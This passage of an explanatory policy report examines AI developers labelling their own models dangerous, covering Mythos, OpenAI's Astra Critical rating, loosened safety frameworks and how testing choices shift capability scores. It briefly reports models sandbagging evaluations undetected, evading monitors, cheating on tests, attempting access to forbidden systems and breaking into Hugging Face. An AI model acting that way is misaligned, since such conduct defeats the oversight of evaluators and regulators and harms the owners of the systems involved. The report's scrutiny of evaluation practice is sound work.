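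The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would place oversight of the most advanced models in a federal framework under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Developers might find a civilian agency easier to approach than the NSA, but moving the decision there would help them assess their own models only if the agency also published more about its threshold.

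The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It regards the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Anthropic has similarly asked for a transparent process, set in law, that applies equally to all leading developers. After June, a company in its position would probably value predictable rules even if they were strict.

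Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of "jailbreaks", methods of getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have prevented the recall. But the companies writing this one have products at stake, so officials would need to test the scores themselves before relying on them.

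Some supporters of stricter rules see the order as a useful start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities as its foundation. If Congress made referral mandatory, though, it would have to tell developers enough about the threshold for them to know when the duty applied.

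## Developers that declare their own models dangerous

Developers began declaring their own models dangerous long before the NSA had a benchmark for dangerous models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could add several convincing paragraphs to a written passage. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. Newspapers called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

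OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over those nine months could mean that OpenAI had been wrong about the danger or that the delay had given other people time to prepare. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so it lost no sales by waiting. A developer with paying customers would risk losing revenue.

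### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic already had a large business when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, described Mythos as the company's most capable model so far, with a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's main claim about hacking was that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself better than all but the most skilled human researchers.

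Anthropic's card for Mythos runs to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model without a general commercial release, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the card. The guide highlights that Anthropic considered Mythos both its best-behaved model and the one that posed the greatest risk of harm through misbehaviour. Mythos's rate of destructive actions in testing was 0.8 per cent, down from 25 per cent two generations earlier, but a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

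Anthropic provided access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers could. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

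The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, since companies usually set list prices above cost. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary of the announcement, lists the price after the preview as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic gave up more by forgoing nine weeks of general sales, from the announcement until 9 June, when it released the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.

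In return, Anthropic got its newest model into the security departments of some of the world's largest companies. If those companies built their routines around Mythos, they would probably keep paying for it after the credits ran out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported about 50 initial partners and announced that the company was adding about 150 more.

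### The charge of marketing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, were among those who suspected that the claimed danger was largely marketing. The suspicion is reasonable. Customers and investors hear "too dangerous to release" as praise, and withholding a model also prevents most outsiders from checking the claim. Purdue's statements about its old OxyContin tablet had already shown that a company can profit from calling its own product hazardous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped build GPT-2 at OpenAI, so he had seen how much attention such a warning attracts.

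A company's willingness to give up revenue by withholding a model is weaker evidence than it seems that its warnings are more than marketing. In the invented example, each day off the market costs the strong developer $10 million and the weak one $1 million. Withholding a model is a poor proof of quality because it costs least for the developer whose model is least in demand. It also costs little for a company that lacks the chips to serve everyone. Mythos cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, so general demand might have been limited anyway. However, Anthropic made its money by selling access to its best models, and it had rivals that were about to release theirs. It probably did lose revenue, but outsiders can't tell how much.

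A better reply is that Mythos found flaws that other people could confirm. A weak model can't discover a real vulnerability in software that experts have searched thoroughly. One early find was a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, that automated tools had missed in five million attempts. By June, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That total is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers could have used. But the partners owned the software and had no obvious reason to invent flaws in it.

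The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic or its partners. It ran Mythos on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. This was good evidence of a real advance, but the network was weakly defended and had a deliberately planted way in, so the result did little to show that Mythos could break into a well-run bank.

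Mythos was ahead of its rivals in early April, but its lead, at least on these tests, was short. On 30 April the institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also completed The Last Ones. Digital Today reports that on the hardest set of separate hacking tasks GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos 68.6 per cent, which is roughly a tie. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the institute attributed the improvement partly to general progress in programming and autonomy, so developers can arrive at dangerous hacking ability without aiming for it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

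The hardest claim to judge is that a general release would have done great harm. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about AI in June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Sceptics can take this as evidence of a false alarm, but Anthropic can reply that defenders made use of their head start.

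By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but these attacks used familiar weaknesses. The agency believed that cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers had helped lower the attackers' costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, attackers seem not to have used new flaws of the kind that made Mythos famous.

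Large numbers of vulnerabilities are still being found. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, noted in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That number can't be credited to Mythos alone, because several companies' models were searching by then. But it makes the strong form of the marketing charge, that the ability itself was hype, very hard to maintain. A weaker form still holds, because Anthropic had something true and alarming to say, and saying it in the most dramatic way was also good for business.

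### The Pentagon's label and the demand for Mythos

Anthropic already had an unwelcome government designation when it announced Mythos. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating the terms on which the military could use Claude. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) attributes the dispute to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

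This label was unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Congress wrote the laws behind it to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, in letters dated 3 March, according to Quartz (2026). Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the label turned out to be narrower. Amodei said the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a military contract (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defense.

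Mythos appeared five weeks after those letters. By 14 April the Treasury and the Pentagon were seeking access to it, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Treasury and DoD Are Now Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, a trade brief that relies on another outlet's reporting. Declaring the model dangerous may have won back the Pentagon, which had just blacklisted Anthropic, but the timing alone does not establish this.

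The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models before Mythos was publicly known, so the dates don't establish that calling the model dangerous created the government's demand. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and that defense staff liked it because it was easy to use. Officials responsible for defending networks would also have wanted the best tool for finding flaws whether or not its maker had called it dangerous. Nor do requests for access show that the government signed a contract. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks before enlarging Glasswing, which is evidence of cooperation but not of a sale. Later that month, after the recall, officials allowed Anthropic to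 supply Mythos 5 to some American organizations, which was not a purchase by the government itself.

Anthropic received the most damaging label in its history after it insisted on limits to how the government could use its model. A developer that expects similar treatment might hesitate to give officials early access to a dangerous model, because it may later want to refuse a request from them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

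Under OpenAI's published definition, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. The requirement therefore covers a model that OpenAI uses only internally, which Executive Order 14409 may never cover. But OpenAI interprets the rule itself. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The Critical rating does not forbid a release once the leadership is satisfied.

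OpenAI first applied the Critical level in two steps, in August and September 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

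OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with human experts, it also built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and took control of the host computer.

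Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. It also warned customers that the new monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at first it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring every outside use of Astra with tools also takes significant computing power.

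Even so, the delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the rating. On 10 August, three days after the first warning, the company also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for approved defenders, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for them, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Companies that have just read about autonomous attacks are likely customers for defensive tools, so the warning had a potential commercial benefit for OpenAI even if it was sincere.

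It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough than whether the rating was right. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, including filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. Still, refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, and OpenAI itself decided that the combined safeguards were sufficient.

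The company reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation undetected. Publishing this can't have helped sales, and a developer interested only in prestige would have had good reason to leave it out.

### The British test

On 1 December the AI Security Institute published the best outside check so far on a developer's claim that its own model is dangerous. The institute built its new simulated network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted entry point.

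| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs in which the model succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. The testers concluded in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models could break into a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had planted for them.

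GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence about its ability on this particular network. If its true success rate there were below 78 per cent, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty. But more runs on the same network would provide little evidence about other networks. The institute judged that the result supports OpenAI's rating, chiefly under the second part of the definition, which covers carrying out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. Success on a single network can't establish the first part, which requires success against many real systems.

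The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended, roughly as if an attacker had already broken in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Turning off the safeguards was the right choice if the aim was to check a capability label, because the label describes what a model can do without them. The missing defenders and the extra access matter more, because they leave it unclear how often the models would succeed against a well-protected company that was watching for attacks.

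Another outside test, by the security company Irregular, gave more mixed results. Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it succeeded on 63 per cent of "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of "Medium" and 39 per cent of "Hard", compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the grades are evidently rough. Neither solved a challenge in the top class, "Elite". These results fit a model that has improved a great deal but still fails against the best defenses. Whether such a model is "Critical" depends on how hardened a target has to be, and OpenAI's definition doesn't give a measure.

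None of this suggests that OpenAI inflated its rating to impress anyone. A government body with nothing to sell had designed Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, and if anything it came away more alarmed than it had expected. The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that the progress of these models changes the risks for every organization. OpenAI couldn't have bought that endorsement. An honest outside test can therefore make the label more valuable to a strong developer while giving a weak one nothing, and this difference makes honesty possible without penalties.

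The institute has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so its report can't show that they are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's. Company labels can't show this either, because OpenAI defines "Critical" itself, and a rival with an equally capable model may have no equivalent level.

### Labels for models that might be dangerous

OpenAI first gave Astra a precautionary label, on 7 August, because it couldn't show that the model was not Critical, though it did not yet believe that it was. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, as it had for every earlier model, but had not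 determined that Opus 4 definitely crossed the threshold for them.

Precautionary labels suit a developer that doesn't know whether its model meets the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Finding out for certain might take a long time, and a developer that applies the label when in doubt can build safeguards in the meantime.

A developer will willingly declare its own model dangerous only if the label is cheap. In the invented example, the strong developer might think there is a 70 per cent chance that its model is above the line. A further test would settle the question but cost $50 million by delaying the launch five days. If the label requires only $50 million of safeguards, accepting it at once costs $50 million and testing first costs $85 million on average, so the developer accepts the label. If the label also brings a 30-day delay, accepting it at once costs $350 million and testing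 first costs $295 million on average, so the developer prefers to test and hopes for a low score.

The ASL-3 designation was a small burden for Anthropic. The company had prepared the protections beforehand and activated them when it launched Opus 4, so customers didn't have to wait. Most customers never asked about weapons, so the protections had little effect on them. Anthropic also got credit for prudence. OpenAI's August designation was a larger burden because it interrupted work on the model, but by then the evidence strongly supported the designation.

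This caution makes the label less informative. As models improve, "We cannot rule it out" will apply to more and more of them, including some that are harmless. A developer could even use the phrase to avoid a thorough test whose result it would have to publish. That would be much safer than skipping the test and saying nothing, but outsiders would still learn less than they would from a real measurement.

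### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also accept a label but dispute what it requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI again applied the label as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards its framework required. The group read the framework as requiring protection against the model's own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users. If that reading is correct, OpenAI broke its published policy, which SB 53 had required it to follow since January. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for a model with a High cyber rating only if the model could also act on its own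 over long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have ruled publicly on the complaint. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work for long without supervision has fewer chances to cause trouble by itself. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, measured the model's autonomy and then chose the interpretation that required less of the company. If courts let developers resolve such ambiguities in their own favour, a law that enforces company policies will reward vague ones. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and treating these policies the same way would give developers a reason to write clearly.

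The argument mattered much less in practice by the time of Astra, when OpenAI named both misuse and unauthorized actions by the model as dangers that its safeguards had to cover. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections tried to get into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. Sol's result suggests that the Midas Project was right to ask about unauthorized actions.

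### Rules that companies loosen

Developers can keep a designation but make it less burdensome by amending the duties that go with it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI added a clause to its framework in April 2025 under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that this doesn't raise the overall level of risk.

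One sensible argument for the clause is that once a dangerous model is freely available, withholding an equally dangerous one protects hardly anyone and sends customers to the less careful company. The clause also makes a developer that is behind its competitors more willing to admit what its model can do, because it loses less when labeling the model dangerous delays a release.

When developers may relax their safeguards to match a competitor's, the least careful developer can influence everyone else's standards. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards and a second relaxes its own to match. A third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Each company may truthfully claim that its own release added little risk, although the three together have made dangerous abilities much easier to obtain. A developer may also be the best-qualified critic of a rival's model, but it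 would gain from a finding that the model is dangerous and badly protected, because that finding would loosen its own obligations.

Anthropic also changed its rules about a week before it activated ASL-3. It made the standard easier to meet by narrowing the security requirements, which no longer included protection against theft by certain insiders with privileged access.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral promise to pause from the third version of its policy. The promise had committed the company to pause if it couldn't make a more dangerous model acceptably safe, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Critics answered that a promise to pause is worth having because it binds a developer even when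 stopping is expensive.

Both points have merit, but the change clearly affects incentives. Under the old policy, a finding that a model was too dangerous could in principle halt Anthropic's most important work, so the company, which employed the testers, had a strong reason to hope for a reassuring result. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. The dangerous-capability label now requires less of the company, which can therefore accept it more easily and report alarming results more freely. Mythos was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy, and its card contained many alarming results. Anthropic also withheld Mythos from general sale less than two months after giving up the promise, so dropping a binding rule didn't end voluntary restraint.

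On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it was revising its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There were good reasons to revisit the document, since most of it dated from 2023, when a Critical model was hypothetical. OpenAI was also adding stronger monitoring. The timing is still awkward, because a developer knows most precisely what it stands to lose from a rule when the rule first applies.

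State law does little to prevent a developer from loosening its rules when it finds its own dangerous-capability label too burdensome. California's SB 53 allows large developers to change their published frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer can therefore legally loosen its rules before explaining why.

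## How testing choices raise or lower a result

A developer has no need to loosen a rule if its model scores below the threshold. The score depends partly on the model's ability and partly on choices the developer usually makes, such as which version of the model to test, what tools and instructions to give it, how many attempts to count, who grades the answers, and which results to publish. Most of these choices have more than one defensible answer.

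A company saves many versions of a model during training, and their abilities differ, so the result depends on the version tested. A version with its safeguards switched on may refuse a question it could answer well. If the grader counts refusals as failures, the test measures the safeguards instead of the ability. Access to tools also affects the result. A model that can't run commands on a computer won't break into a network, even if it can answer detailed questions about networks.

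A model's score depends partly on how graders treat cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases in which GPT-5 cheated during testing. Graders who miss the cheating will record too many successes, but counting every such attempt as a failure may record too few, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

The format of the answers can also change a model's score. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 had both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached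 a ceiling, which hid the newer model's progress. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of avoiding it.

### Counting attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, so it succeeds at least once about 92 per cent of the time. The developer can truthfully report a success rate of 5 per cent for single attempts, 40 per cent for at least one success in ten, or 92 per cent for at least one in 50.

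The right figure depends on what an attacker could do. Someone looking for a software flaw can test each attempt on their own computer and needs only one to work. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on the British test network had a median cost of $168, and at that price 50 attempts would cost $8,400. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can't easily tell one good answer from 49 bad ones, so the single-attempt figure is probably closer to the real danger in that case.

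The arithmetic also depends on the attempts being independent. A model might average 5 per cent per attempt on a test of 100 tasks. If it has a 5 per cent chance of solving each task, allowing 50 attempts raises its score to about 92 per cent. If it always solves the same five tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts change nothing. Readers who see only the average can't tell which case applies.

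A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model with a 5 per cent success rate fails ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, so a developer that stopped after ten attempts would probably report no successes.

### Choosing among scores

Every measured score includes some random error, so a developer that picks the highest of several scores is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model, and random error shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within 10 points of the true value. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points (two standard deviations) too high. With ten variants, it will be about 15 points too high.

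A developer that wants to avoid designation can test several versions of a model and submit the one with the lowest score. Suppose the threshold is 60, the model's true score is 62, and the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 2 points. A single test puts the model below the threshold 16 per cent of the time. If the developer tests five equally capable versions, the lowest score is below the threshold 58 per cent of the time. An outsider who retested the submitted version would find it above the threshold 84 per cent of the time.

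### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The figure of 27 variants comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

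"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that the leaderboard let some developers test many private variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. By the paper's count, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 variants on the leaderboard for images.

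Singh and several colleagues disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They tested the practice with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap, but a developer that could discard the lower rating would have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper also reports a simulation of the gain from testing more variants, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

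A rating earned by picking the best variant can still be accurate if that variant really is better and the developer releases it. New votes after the release gradually correct for luck. The rating misleads people if they receive a different model, or if the winning variant is better only at collecting votes. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that the second can happen. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

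In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick. A note in its announcement acknowledged that the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard added it. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected developers to, and they updated the policy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

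The operators rejected much of the paper's criticism, replying that they had described pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could use. The last point is reasonable, but readers could discount a winning score if they knew how many variants had competed for it, and the operators could publish that number without the scores. The paper recommends going further, including by permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

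### Weak tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers have sometimes put much less work into finding out how dangerous their models are than into scoring well on leaderboards. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities and collected examples of weak elicitation, including one from Meta.

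| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic got the lower score, METR the higher |
| AI research test, Google DeepMind | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind later counted several attempts |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the elicitation |

Anthropic's and METR's scores for one model differed by ten times the gain that Anthropic measured between that model and its successor, though Anthropic had cautioned that the two teams' scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but he thinks Meta's tests couldn't have ruled out danger. He calls his examples cherry-picked, so they show how much elicitation can change a score but not how often developers get it badly wrong.

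At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic counted only one attempt at each AI research task. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, for the good reason that a model which passes a task 10 per cent of the time can probably be improved to pass it much more often.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is about how developers interpret their results. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges and concluded that its models weren't dangerous, but it never specified what score would have changed that conclusion. If a developer doesn't set a threshold in advance, it can treat any score as reassuring.

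Reed and colleagues made a more systematic comparison by grading the model reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 28-item reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). The companies' safety teams had a chance to object to the grades. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports available, so other companies' reports were presumably worse.

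Leaving out a comparison can also make a result look milder. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. (The experts had taken a harder version of one test.)

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a tool for tracking how developers and others report test results, found that systematic gaps in reporting remain across 101,843 results for 5,816 models.

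Outside reviewers have also questioned how Anthropic interprets less rigorous evidence. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as negative. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence that had since appeared.

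### Weak effort and intent

None of these reviews shows that a developer lowered a dangerous-capability score on purpose, and Stein-Perlman doesn't accuse anyone of it. Outsiders also can't tell how much the published scores understate what models can do, because they see only some of the testing choices behind those scores.

A lack of effort is hard to distinguish from an intent to get a low score, because both can produce the same test. Suppose a company gives two engineers one week to test its model for hacking ability before launch. They allow one attempt per task, fix only the most obvious faults and report a low score. The managers may have been short of staff, or they may have wanted a low score and known they would get one without telling the engineers to do a bad job. A company may also recheck only unwelcome scores, and each decision to recheck can seem sensible to the people making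 it. And a model may underperform by itself, without anyone at the company wanting it to.

Most of the evidence that would show whether a developer deliberately lowered a score is inside the company. It might include a higher score that the developer never published, a message asking for a lower one, or budgets showing that the same team worked much harder on the tests used in advertising. A regulator that punished only deliberate sandbagging could seldom prove a case without access to such records.

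A developer can also publish an exaggerated score without intending to mislead. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of Google's PaLM, an early language model that looked better in its announcement than it later proved to be for most uses. One reason was that prompting a model to work through intermediate steps, which helps most models, often made PaLM worse. Two teams could therefore rank the same models differently without either cheating.

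### How assessors check

An assessor can more easily judge how much effort a developer put into a test if the developer has to describe it. A report that follows the STREAM standard gives the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the elicitation methods, and the number of runs. These details let another team repeat the test and see whether a little more work raises the score. Assessors should also describe their own position. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the assessors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access.

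Assessors can also switch off a model's safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra, and can test a model of known ability as a positive control.

Independent repetition is the most direct check, and it is easiest with open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as done without company involvement. With a closed model, an assessor testing before release must accept the developer's timetable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. By then a developer may have been using the model internally for months, and an assessor with a few days can't do much elicitation.

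When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. The checklist isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI supplied the answers. But proving that a written answer was false would be much easier than proving a lack of effort, which gives a developer some reason to answer truthfully.

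### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside their offices, where the assessors could in principle see some of the records that distinguish weak effort from intent.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a six-member team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's published conclusions. However, it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

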